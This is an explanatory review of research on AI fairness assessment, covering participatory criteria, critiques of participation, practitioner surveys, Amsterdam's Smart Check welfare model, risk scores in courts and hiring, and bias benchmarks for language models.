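Researchers usually choose the fairness metric themselves. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, instead asked 18 people without AI training to decide how to judge a program that rates loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Each session took about 95 minutes:

1. The participant looked at the program's inputs and described in their own words what would make it fair.
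2. The researchers explained eight standard fairness metrics, using pictures.
3. The participant turned their ideas into criteria that could be measured, with software that let them choose a standard metric, combine several or create a new one. They also set the amount of unfairness they would accept.
4. The software, or a researcher writing code on the spot, tested the program against the criteria and showed the result.

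The participants produced 47 criteria, between one and five each.

| Kind of criterion | Criteria | Participants who used it |
|---|---|---|
| One standard metric | 15 | 8 |
| Several standard metrics combined | 8 | 6 |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about how the program decides | 18 | 12 |

Auditors often apply one metric to a few legally protected characteristics, but the participants also considered other characteristics. Of the 15 criteria that used one standard metric, only two concerned age or gender. One participant wanted creditworthy unskilled workers to have the same chance of a good rating as other creditworthy applicants. Another wanted to protect people over 65 as well as those under 25, although people working with credit data usually protect only the young.

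Three people wanted the program to reject as few creditworthy applicants as possible overall, and did not compare groups. Each had independently arrived at the false negative rate, which was not among the metrics the researchers had explained.

The largest category was rules about how the program decides. Some participants wanted to remove inputs such as gender or whether the applicant had a telephone. Others would let the program have the information but give it no weight, or wanted credit history to matter most. The crowd workers in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment could not have expressed any of these views, because they saw only predictions and outcomes. Their strong preference for demographic parity may therefore partly reflect the choices they were given.

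Some of the participants' rules would not prevent the unfairness they were worried about. For example, the hospital software that underestimated how ill Black patients were did not use race as an input, so a rule against using race would not have stopped it. Affected people can explain what they value, but they may need a technical specialist to work out whether a rule would protect it.

Luo and colleagues trained their program on the German Credit dataset. The dataset's sex column is faulty, which makes the results for gender unreliable but doesn't affect the evidence about which criteria people chose. The participants were not subject to the program, and no lender had agreed to use the criteria. Twelve participants had taken out a loan before, so they knew what it was like to apply for credit, but the study passes the stakeholder test only on a lenient reading.

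### Objections to participation

An organisation can consult people about a system, ignore what they say and then present the system as having public support. Critics call this "participation washing", and Sloane and colleagues objected to it in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022). Pandey and Saxena looked for signs of the practice in 22 documents about public agencies in Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland.

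Allegheny County uses software that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. The county said community engagement had been a priority and mentioned six project meetings. Pandey and Saxena found that the outside stakeholders in its evaluation were professionals and organisations, including service providers, advocacy groups and a family court judge. None of the documents recorded families as participants. In a separate 2019 study, Brown and colleagues heard affected families object to treating poverty as a sign of danger to children. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that considered this objection.

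Pandey and Saxena argue that agencies decide in advance how to record participation, for example as attendance figures or categories of feedback. These records can include a suggestion about data security but not the view that the system should not exist. They call this the "legibility trap".

The Allegheny evidence is weaker than it first appears. Pandey and Saxena planned to include a community-written document in each case, but their list for Allegheny contains only official reports and accompanying evaluations. Families may have attended some of the meetings without appearing in these records. The documents do support the narrower criticism that the county published little about what anyone said at the meetings or whether those comments changed the software.

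Participation also takes time and effort, often without pay. Detroit police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or city council approval. Residents campaigned against it for years and spoke at council hearings, but the council voted in 2020 to extend it. Tawana Petty, one of the campaigners, described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena consider it a harm in itself when officials repeatedly ask people to speak and then do not respond.

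Workshops can also burden participants. Kim and colleagues cite Harrington and colleagues, who regard participatory design as a privileged activity and argue that researchers ask people to imagine better technology without considering how hard that is for communities with few resources, or why those communities may distrust researchers.

Payment deals with part of this objection. Dinkar and colleagues paid the charities for their time, and Luo and colleagues gave each participant a $20 voucher. But people who are paid fairly for their opinion may still have no influence over the decision, which was the campaigners' main complaint in Detroit.

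It can also be unclear who speaks for a group. At the 2020 vote in Detroit, Petty said that the city was using racially biased technology against Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councilmember replied that crime victims wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that the councilmember treated a charge of racism as just one preference among several. The criticism is fair, but crime victims are also affected residents, and some may be Black residents whom the cameras record too. Inviting more affected people would therefore not have removed the disagreement.

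Charity workers who represent survivors in research know about many cases and can save survivors from having to describe their abuse again. But they may not share the survivors' views, and survivors also disagree with one another. In one of Dinkar and colleagues' focus groups, young survivors all wanted automated replies to be labelled as automated, but they disagreed about whether the replies should appear to come from a man. Some thought abusers would take a man more seriously. Researchers can at least report such disagreements and say whom they spoke to, since "expert" in counterspeech papers sometimes means an NGO worker and sometimes a computer scientist.

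Pandey and Saxena think better workshops will not be enough, and that affected communities need legal power that does not depend on the agency's goodwill. Advisory bodies usually lack that power. Amsterdam's council of welfare clients, for instance, could object to a fraud-detection model but could not stop the city from trying it. Oakland's law requires advance approval and a yearly review.

The Oakland system has legal power but has not worked smoothly. The commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff to obtain information from city departments. The campaign group Secure Justice sued, arguing that the police and the City Attorney's office had broken the law by withholding documents the commission had requested. Pandey and Saxena compared the powers and official records of the three places, not what happened to residents, so they cannot tell whether Oakland's rules reduced harm.

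## What practitioners and conference members report

Several teams have asked people what they think of published AI ethics research and whether they can use it, which counts of papers cannot show. Some teams questioned researchers who write and review for FAccT, and others questioned practitioners, meaning people who build or evaluate AI products, mostly in companies. The answers are opinions and recollections, so they cannot confirm or correct the counts.

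### A questionnaire for FAccT members

Besides coding papers, Laufer and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers from FAccT's first four years, and 60 replied (6.5%). Respondents rated five broad research topics from 1 to 5 on intellectual merit, benefit to society ("broader impact") and priority for future work.

Respondents rated algorithm development fairly high on merit but clearly lower on impact and priority, where it ranked below three of the other four topics. This fits the complaint that technical work on fairness has had little effect. But respondents also rated philosophy, history and culture comparatively low, so they didn't simply prefer conceptual work to mathematics. Laufer and colleagues suggest that philosophers may have better places to publish. Among areas of application, respondents thought FAccT research had done the most good in criminal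 justice and hiring, and the least in education and internet advertising.

Laufer and colleagues conclude that members generally believe the conference's broader impact has been less than expected, but respondents meant different things by "impact". Some meant changes in policy or software, or benefits to the communities that algorithms harm. Others meant better public understanding of AI, ethical training for AI experts, or new ways of thinking among scholars. For example, the proof that two fairness metrics conflict has had a large impact on how scholars think, but perhaps none on policy or software. One respondent also described a negative impact, in which companies adopt technical fixes that achieve nothing.

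In their written comments, several respondents agreed with the critics of abstraction, saying that FAccT researchers fail to address the real problems of affected communities and tend to improve a technology step by step without asking where it is appropriate. But one respondent asked whether members wanted to be people who do things or people who complain about things, and another had heard colleagues speak of engineers with disdain. Several worried about corporate influence, but some of them still wanted industry researchers to contribute.

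So few people replied that the survey is weak evidence of what the membership as a whole thinks. If half of the 60 respondents held some view, the share among all 918 members could be anywhere from 3% to 97%, depending on what the other 858 thought. People with strong feelings about the conference were probably more likely to answer. The mailing list also left out authors whose papers FAccT had rejected. Laufer and colleagues don't report how many respondents made each criticism.

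The respondents were politically similar too. Of the 54 who described their views, 67% chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". The most common description among the rest was "socialist". FAccT may have very few conservative members, or its conservative members may not have replied. The political similarity matters most for questions such as how far to trust companies, where political views probably affect the answer.

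### The 2025 consultation

Dudy and colleagues tried a more open method, in which FAccT members wrote the statements that other members voted on. At the June 2025 conference in Athens, six people working in pairs completed phrases such as "FAccT should not…" and produced 33 statements. The researchers then put the statements on Polis, a website where people can agree, disagree or pass on short statements and add their own, but cannot reply to one another. By the start of August, 128 people had cast 4,531 votes. Dudy and colleagues compare the 128 voters with the 1,966 members of FAccT's main Slack channel, which gives a participation rate of 6.5%, the same as for the questionnaire.

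The table shows the results for some of the 59 usable statements, shortened here.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run local meetups for people who cannot get a visa | 71% | 0% | 29% |
| Charge less to people from poorer countries | 68% | 14% | 19% |
| Stop paying for people to attend, to reduce reliance on sponsors | 3% | 72% | 25% |
| Engage in real participatory design | 48% | 13% | 40% |
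| Take only as much industry money as the conference needs | 38% | 28% | 35% |
| FAccT is not inclusive to non-academics | 29% | 24% | 47% |

Voters agreed most about making the FAccT conference easier to attend and were less sure what its research should achieve. For example, 41% agreed that FAccT does badly at giving non-academics practical guidance for building responsible technology, and 42% passed. None of the statements they voted on mentioned deployed systems, so the vote does not show whether members want more research on them.

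The Polis vote corrected one impression from the conference's public meeting, where a member who raised concerns about corporate funding received a standing ovation. In the vote, only 34% agreed that large companies should not sponsor FAccT, and 43% disagreed. Because the vote was anonymous, people could register disagreement that applause would not show.

Seventy-two percent supported a statement that FAccT should include more people and topics from outside the US and Europe and should also scrutinise the prominence of corporate papers. Some may have agreed because they cared only about the first part, so the figure does not measure concern about companies.

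Early contributors strongly influenced the agenda. Only nine people returned to vote on newer statements, so statements from the original session received many more votes than later ones. At most 50 people voted on the local meetups, for instance. Dudy and colleagues collected no demographic information and could not stop someone from voting twice on different devices.

They gave the conference leadership a draft report that separated practical proposals from broader aims and widely supported statements from divisive ones. They had no commitment from the organisers to act on it, and they report no resulting change. This counts as consultation on the scale of participation used for AI projects. Voters seemed unsure whether feedback makes a difference, since 57% passed on a statement that FAccT does well at acting on earlier requests.

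### What product teams needed in 2019

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of fairness work in company product teams. The researchers interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed a wider group of 267. They found three main mismatches between published methods and what the teams needed.

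Most fairness researchers took a dataset as given and adjusted the model, but most interviewees thought the best place to intervene was data collection. Among the roughly 56 survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, the most common approach was to collect more training data, which 73% had done. A researcher who uses the Adult dataset cannot study that option because its data come from interviews in 1994, and no more can be collected from that year.

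The second was that most methods for measuring fairness require each person's race or sex, which companies often do not have. US school policies and privacy law, for example, typically prevent education companies from collecting this data about pupils. A team working on automated hiring built a tool to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but did not use it because it was unreliable.

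Errors in such a tool can hide a real gap. In the hiring example at the start, the program passed 50% of group A and 35% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.70. Suppose the tool puts 20% of each group's applicants in the wrong group, whether or not they passed. The pass rate is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 35% = 47% for the people it labels A and 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 50% = 38% for those it labels B. The measured ratio is 0.81, so a program that breaks the four-fifths rule appears to satisfy it.

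The third mismatch was in the kind of product. Researchers mostly studied decisions with clear outcomes, such as whom to hire or release, while many teams worked on chatbots, web search or software that describes photographs. One team's software often labelled pictures of female doctors as nurses. The team solved this by replacing both labels with "healthcare professional", which required no fairness metric.

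Teams also lacked time and support. Only 21% of survey respondents said their team gave fairness at least a lot of priority, and 36% said it gave none. Interviewees often learned of serious problems from customer complaints or the press.

The practitioners in this study were probably more concerned about fairness than most. Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had received bad publicity, and many interviewees had worked on fairness in their own time. Less motivated teams may have had more basic problems than a shortage of suitable methods.

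### What has changed since

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published from 2019 to August 2025. In the early studies, fairness testing usually depended on a few committed employees or followed a public scandal. From 2023, more practitioners described regular procedures and specialist jobs. Some companies now keep internal databases of failures that users report, and some practitioners' performance targets include documentation.

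The evidence for this improvement is mainly what practitioners say. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, while only three involved observing people at work and two were controlled experiments. Comparing early studies with later ones is also risky, because the participants differ. Vaast's study avoids that problem because it uses interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought AI ethics had come to matter more, but this doesn't show that their products had become fairer. For example, Pymetrics' regular check did not prevent some of its models from having an adverse impact.

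The review's nine authors include three from the 2019 study and Selbst, who described the five traps. Deng and colleagues still find that practitioners lack training and support from their employers, and that many tools do not suit a particular product or way of working. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia.

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) gives a less encouraging account, based on interviews with 26 practitioners across 23 countries. Participants reported unclear definitions of fairness, tight deadlines and little help with metrics. Their teams often put fairness behind model performance and unfinished features. The two accounts could both be true if large Western companies have set up procedures that many other employers lack, but neither study tested this.

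Boufaied and colleagues illustrate the problem of definition with a requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly regardless of their financial background. A programmer cannot test this without knowing which facts about an applicant's finances the lender may still consider. That is a decision about lending policy, so no metric can supply the answer.

Practitioners make similar complaints about the newer tests for generative AI. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluate products built on language models. The interviews concerned representational harms, which occur when a system demeans a group, portrays it unfavourably or ignores it. The participants knew of many public datasets and tests, but no more than two participants used any one of them.

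All 12 participants had rejected at least one test because they doubted that it measured the right thing or suited their product. One examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in software that detects hate speech, and found that many of the examples merely contained words about gender. Another was evaluating a workplace product, but the available tests contained ordinary conversations. Half were uncomfortable using public tests, partly because a model may have been trained on the answers. Even when a test was valid, participants could not always tell how high a score had to be to indicate a problem.

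Researchers could fix only some of these faults. Some employers prohibited outside tools for security reasons, and some participants had no time to look for existing tests. Harvey and colleagues sent unsolicited emails to 73 other practitioners and got one interview, partly because many had signed confidentiality agreements. They warn that their participants probably had more trouble with public tests than most practitioners, so the study shows which problems can occur but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

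### What articles for practitioners recommend

Practitioners also read blogs, company reports and technical guides. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) collected 686 relevant passages from 65 such non-academic documents. These passages are evidence of the advice available to practitioners, but not of what practitioners think or do.

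Data is the most frequently cited cause of unfairness in the documents. Of 231 passages on causes, 112 concern biased or unrepresentative data and 48 concern the design of the model. But of 202 passages on managing fairness, 55 concern model training and methods of reducing bias, and only 30 concern collecting and preparing data. These categories exaggerate the mismatch between blaming the data and adjusting the model, which also appeared in 2019, because the category for model training and bias reduction includes methods that rebalance a dataset before training.

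Far fewer passages deal with decisions at the start of a project. Fourteen concern requirements and policies, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the advice is mostly about reacting to unfairness once a model exists. A long guide can supply many passages and a short article only one, so a few long guides may skew the totals.

### Where practitioners and critics part ways

Practitioners and the critics of abstraction agree that a fairness method should suit a particular use. The teams in 2019 wanted metrics for their own kind of product, and the people evaluating language models rejected tests that were too general. Some practitioners also wanted to judge the whole system. A manager of educational software compared it to a medical treatment, whose effects on different groups have to be measured. This is close to Narayanan's view that statistics about a model are not enough.

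The sources disagree about how far methods should be reusable. Interviewees in 2019 asked for standard checklists and automatic scans, while Selbst and colleagues warned that a method that works in one setting may fail in another. As a compromise, Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers publish tests that practitioners can adapt, and that practitioners check that each adapted version is still valid. This would keep the tests suited to their context but add work for teams that already say they are short of time.

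Some of the people Holstein and colleagues approached distrusted researchers who had gained from criticising products in public without helping to improve them. But the same study found that teams often discovered serious faults only after release, so an outside auditor can give a product team information it needs, even if the team resents the public criticism.

The conflict is sharpest when affected people want a system withdrawn. In the 2019 survey, 66% of respondents wanted help estimating how much more data they would need to fix a fairness problem. Suppose the makers of a facial recognition product ask researchers how many more photographs of darker-skinned women to collect. A good answer would meet their need and could prevent wrongful arrests. But it would not satisfy residents like those in Detroit who opposed any police use of the technology, and it could weaken their case by removing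 one of their objections.

Studies of practitioners are unlikely to reveal much support for withdrawing a product. Interviewers usually ask how teams find and fix problems while building a product, so they take the product for granted. Employees also have obvious reasons not to say their employer should stop selling it. They can more easily drop one part of a product, as the photograph team did with its "doctor" and "nurse" labels.

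Practitioners cannot simply speak for the public. Deng and colleagues describe a survey by Jakesch and colleagues in which a representative sample of Americans gave more priority to transparency, accountability and privacy than AI practitioners did, while the practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance. In 2019, a search engine team tried to show a wider range of people in its image results for "CEO", which mostly showed white men. Many users objected that the company was manipulating the results. Those users were not necessarily the people most affected, who might include women looking for evidence that someone like them could do the job.

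## Whether benchmark fairness results hold in use

Practitioners who reject a public fairness test often doubt that its results apply to their own product. Critics of abstract research argue more broadly that a model can be fair on a dataset and unfair once an organisation uses it. Few studies have followed one system from its development data into live use. The fullest record comes from a welfare project in Amsterdam that ended in 2023.

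### How a good result can fail

The share of a model's flags that are wrong depends on the cases it scores. Suppose a welfare agency trains a model on 1,000 past cases, half of which contained a serious mistake. The model flags 70% of the flawed cases and 30% of the sound ones, so 150 of its 500 flags, or 30%, are wrong. The agency then runs it on 1,000 new applications, 70 of which contain a serious mistake. At the same two rates, the model flags 49 flawed applications and 279 sound ones, so 85% of its flags are wrong.

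A gap between groups can appear in the same way. The share of a whole group that a model wrongly flags is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that made no mistake. If the false positive rate is 30% in two groups and half of each made a mistake, the model wrongly flags 15% of each. If, among the new applicants, only 5% of one group and 20% of the other made a mistake, the same model wrongly flags 28.5% and 24%.

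A label that measures the wrong thing is harder to notice, because testers usually check the model against that same label. The hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness would have passed such a test on new patients as easily as on old ones. Testers can find this error in live data only if someone also measures what the label was meant to represent.

Officials can also act unevenly on a model's output, as in the framing trap. Suppose a model flags 20% of each of two groups. If officials act on 90% of the flags in one group and 60% in the other, they take action against 18% of the first group and 12% of the second. To raise the second group's rate to 18%, a programmer would have to make the model flag 30% of that group, and the model would then fail a test of equal flagging.

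The gap of six points doesn't show which group the officials treated worse. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and 200 flags, 80 of them wrong. If officials ignore flags at random, they act wrongly against 72 people in the first group and 48 in the second. If they spot wrong flags and ignore only those, the numbers are 60 and 0. The second group then fares much better than the first, but for a reason that most people would welcome. A researcher needs to know what happened to each flag to tell these cases apart.

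A system's decisions can shape the data that later models learn from. Suppose 10% of the people in each of two groups of 1,000 have made a mistake, and an agency checks 300 people in the first group and 100 in the second. It finds 30 mistakes in the first group and 10 in the second. If it then divides next year's 400 checks in proportion to the mistakes it found, it will again check 300 and 100 people, and each year's records will seem to justify this split. An analyst who divided mistakes by checks would get 10% for both groups, but could do so only if the agency had recorded everyone it checked.

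### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate, a decision caseworkers normally make. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and to find real problems in a larger share of investigations.

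Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. The history below comes mainly from their article, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the measurements come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust these totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the totals largely agreed with the city's internal reports.

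The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that staff had applied the label subjectively.

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures of fairness for the first version of the model.

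| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure and on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the third because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. That measure is also practical because it requires reliable information only about the people the model flagged. For everyone else, the city had to rely on a caseworker's opinion.

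Lighthouse Reports writes that narrowing the gap on one measure always widens it on another. This claim is stronger than the incompatibility theorem, which rules out equality on every measure but allows two gaps to narrow together. For example, if the model flagged fewer non-Dutch people with sound applications, the first, third and fourth gaps would all narrow, and only the gap in the share of flags that were wrong would widen.

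To test the first version, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had investigators check the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones. The city then retrained the model, giving more weight to flawed applications from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality, and doing the reverse for sound applications. This weakened the link the model had learned between mistakes and traits that are more common among non-Western applicants.

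The correction worked in testing. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences.

| Who or what did the flagging | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, on past applications | Men (by 14%), non-Dutch applicants (by 30%), people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely) |
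| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Western and non-Western applicants almost equal |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports found that parents, too, were more likely to be wrongly flagged, a disparity the city had not checked for. The reweighting had widened this gap for full-time parents.

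### Why the bias reversed

The cause isn't clear from the pilot. The cut-off for flagging was probably too low for live applications, since the model was trained on cases in which mistakes were far more common. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix, but finds the reversal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants harder to explain. The correction may have been too strong for the new applicants, or the mix of applicants may have changed.

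Chance could also explain the gap, and Lighthouse Reports' methodology includes no test for it. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in six. These numbers are hypothetical, and the real ones may have been more or less conclusive. The pilot at least failed to confirm the equality that the city had found in testing, but it is weaker evidence that the model had a lasting bias against women.

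Comparing the model with caseworkers over the same months would have helped, but the accounts conflict on whether this was possible. The joint article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports' methodology describes the model as fully replacing the old process, which would have left the city nothing to compare it with. Lighthouse Reports also places the pilot between June and August 2023, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public database of government algorithms, gives April to July.

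### The objections and the decision to stop

The Participation Council, the city's advisory body of welfare clients, had 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates. City staff presented the plan to them in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

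Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input" on the design. The city did drop age and several other variables after meetings with the council, but the council wanted no algorithm at all. A successful pilot would not have resolved its objection about rights. The council had also worried about discrimination. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the possibility of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" for opposing the trial.

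Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fairness to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. The city had not tried to correct for gender, and women were among the groups that fared worse in the pilot.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot was over. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024.) The project's manager had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated it had spent €500,000 on the work, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

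Amsterdam then went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the same project had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The criticism is reasonable, because the live model and the caseworkers were biased in the same direction, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. But the city had no evidence that the model was better than the caseworkers, so it had little reason to keep paying for it.

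### Risk scores and shortlists in human hands

In Amsterdam, the model itself behaved differently in live use. A model can also behave as it did in testing and still produce unequal results, because the people who receive its output treat it unequally. The best-studied example is Kentucky's bail reform, which Narayanan uses as evidence. Megan Stevenson found that rural and urban judges responded differently to the reform, that it raised the number of releases only a little, and that the change faded as judges returned to their old habits.

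Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) examined the same state, where the law made release without a cash payment the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, but judges could override it. Albright found that they did so more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. A test of the score alone would have missed this difference because the defendants had the same risk level.

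Simulations can make such tools look better than they are in use. Narayanan quotes a 2018 paper in which Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions. In their simulation, courts could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime, and reduce racial disparities at the same time. Those gains depend on courts following the algorithm, but Kentucky's judges could ignore the scores they were given and often did.

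Human decisions are also part of the hiring service run by Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency. An analyst turns an employer's requirements into search terms, the commercial platform TalentClue returns matching profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist for the employer. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

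Overall, men and women had almost the same outcomes, but in jobs with mid-range salaries, women's impact ratio for shortlisting was 0.786, just below the four-fifths threshold, and for women aged 46 to 55 it was 0.77. The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so the date of an audit could have changed its conclusion.

People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the records contained none of them. This was the largest gap, and comparing candidates within the system could not reveal it. Such a complete absence looks more like the effect of a rule or missing data than of thousands of separate decisions by analysts.

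Galdón-Clavell measured these gaps but could not determine who or what caused them. TalentClue keeps its matching rules secret. Barcelona Activa does not record the search terms, the profiles each search left out, or the analysts' reasons. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience, so some of the differences between groups might reflect qualifications.

### Evidence that results can hold

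Fairness found in testing sometimes lasts. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) studied real policy problems in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety, where a public body or charity had limited help to give out. They set a separate cut-off for each group after training each model, which made the models much fairer with almost no loss of accuracy. The result held across the different settings and over time.

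Work by Rodolfa and colleagues is evidence against the common assumption that an organisation must give up much accuracy to treat groups equally. It also shows that a simple correction can keep working on later records from the same programme, whereas Amsterdam's correction did not. But the researchers compared predictions with records and did not measure what happened to people after staff acted on a list. Their result therefore addresses concerns about a changing population better than concerns about staff using predictions unevenly.

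In the pymetrics records, too, a check before release seems to have been a fairly good guide to how a model would treat applicants, though not a reliable one for any single job. Of the 772 positions that Bommasani and colleagues tested for adverse impact on Black applicants, 690, or 89%, showed no statistically significant breach of the four-fifths rule. Some of those 690 may have had too few applicants for a breach to reach significance, so 89% is an upper estimate of how often the company's check held.

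Conditions at pymetrics were favourable for benchmark fairness results to hold in use, because its reference group had played the same games as the applicants and the model's recommendations did not pass through a judge or caseworker. Critics of abstract research have a stronger case where the test data come from an unrelated source, such as census records from 1994, or where officials have a lot of discretion.

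### Short bias tests and longer tasks

People use one language model for thousands of purposes, so its developers can't test it on the exact people and task it will be used for, as a company can with a hiring model. They often use short, standard tests instead. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) checked whether one kind of short test predicts how models behave when they write longer text.

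The short test gives a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compares how likely it is to continue with a male word or a female one. Lum and colleagues used 40 occupations and calculated three scores:

- Neutrality is the average size of the gap between male and female words, whichever is more likely.
- Skew is the average lead of male words, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out.
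- Stereotype is the average lead of the gender that is more common in the occupation.

Suppose a model gives "nurse" an 80% chance of a female word and "engineer" an 80% chance of a male one. It scores 0.6 on both neutrality and stereotype, but zero on skew.

They then had the models write bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users, and short paragraphs for people learning English, all about someone with one of the 40 occupations. They counted how often the person was male or female and calculated the same three scores. If the short test predicted behavior in the longer tasks, it would rank the models in much the same order as those tasks did. The nine rank correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12, close to zero. The longer tasks were also only weakly correlated with one another, with averages between 0.04 and 0.18.

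The comparison covered only seven models. With so few, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Lum and colleagues report that in nine attempts, the model that scored as least biased on the short test was never the least biased on the matching longer task. Someone picking at random would also miss all nine about a quarter of the time. The study gives no reason to trust the short test as a guide to other tasks, but it doesn't prove that the test is useless.

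Bias tests still give conflicting results on newer models. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. Eight tests detected gender bias about occupations. On the other two, which are among the most cited, the models nearly always gave neutral answers. The eight tests' rankings of the models agreed no better than chance, with an agreement score of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

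The tests even showed bias in opposite directions. When Guey and colleagues made models choose between two equally qualified candidates from different social classes, the models picked the working-class one in 273 of 278 decisions. In a similar choice between a man and a woman, they mostly favoured the woman. But when the models wrote freely, they kept to the usual stereotypes. An employer who relied on a writing test might therefore expect a hiring tool to favour men when it would favour women.

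Guey and colleagues think the tests disagree because they measure different things. Noise could also explain much of the disagreement, because each test had only 12 to 40 items and most gave unstable rankings even when compared with themselves. Adding six weaker models made several of the tests more consistent without making them agree, which supports their view. But some of those tests were still too unreliable to agree consistently with each other.

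Two other studies suggest why a single bias score is a poor guide to how a model behaves in other settings. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that the same models looked almost unbiased when they judged demographic groups one at a time, but showed strong stereotypes when they had to compare groups. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) tested 13 models and found that all stereotyped more when the prompt was set in 1990 than in 2030. Changing the intended audience shifted some models' scores by 13 percentage points and hardly affected others.

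None of these studies used records of what people ask chatbots. Lum and colleagues wrote their own prompts and recommend that later research examine real conversations. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025) partly did this by adding an analysis of Chinese-language replies from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations. It could compare how the replies described "us" and "them", but some gendered pronouns were too rare for a balanced comparison of men and women. The WildChat replies also came from OpenAI's models, whereas the controlled tests used Chinese models. Matching results would therefore show that a pattern is widespread, but not that a model's test score predicts how that model behaves with users.

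No study from 2026 appears to have directly compared models' fairness benchmark scores with their bias in use. A company could do this by scoring several versions of its model on a standard benchmark, then measuring bias in a random sample of each version's conversations.

### How to word a fairness claim

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by claiming only what the study's design can support. The examples in the last column are invented.

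| Design | What it can show about cause | A claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment on a benchmark dataset | Whether a method changed a model's output on those records | "On 2018 census records from California, the method halved the gap in false positive rates" |
| Test on an organisation's past cases | The same, for people like those the organisation deals with | "On last year's applications, the model would have wrongly flagged equal shares of both groups" |
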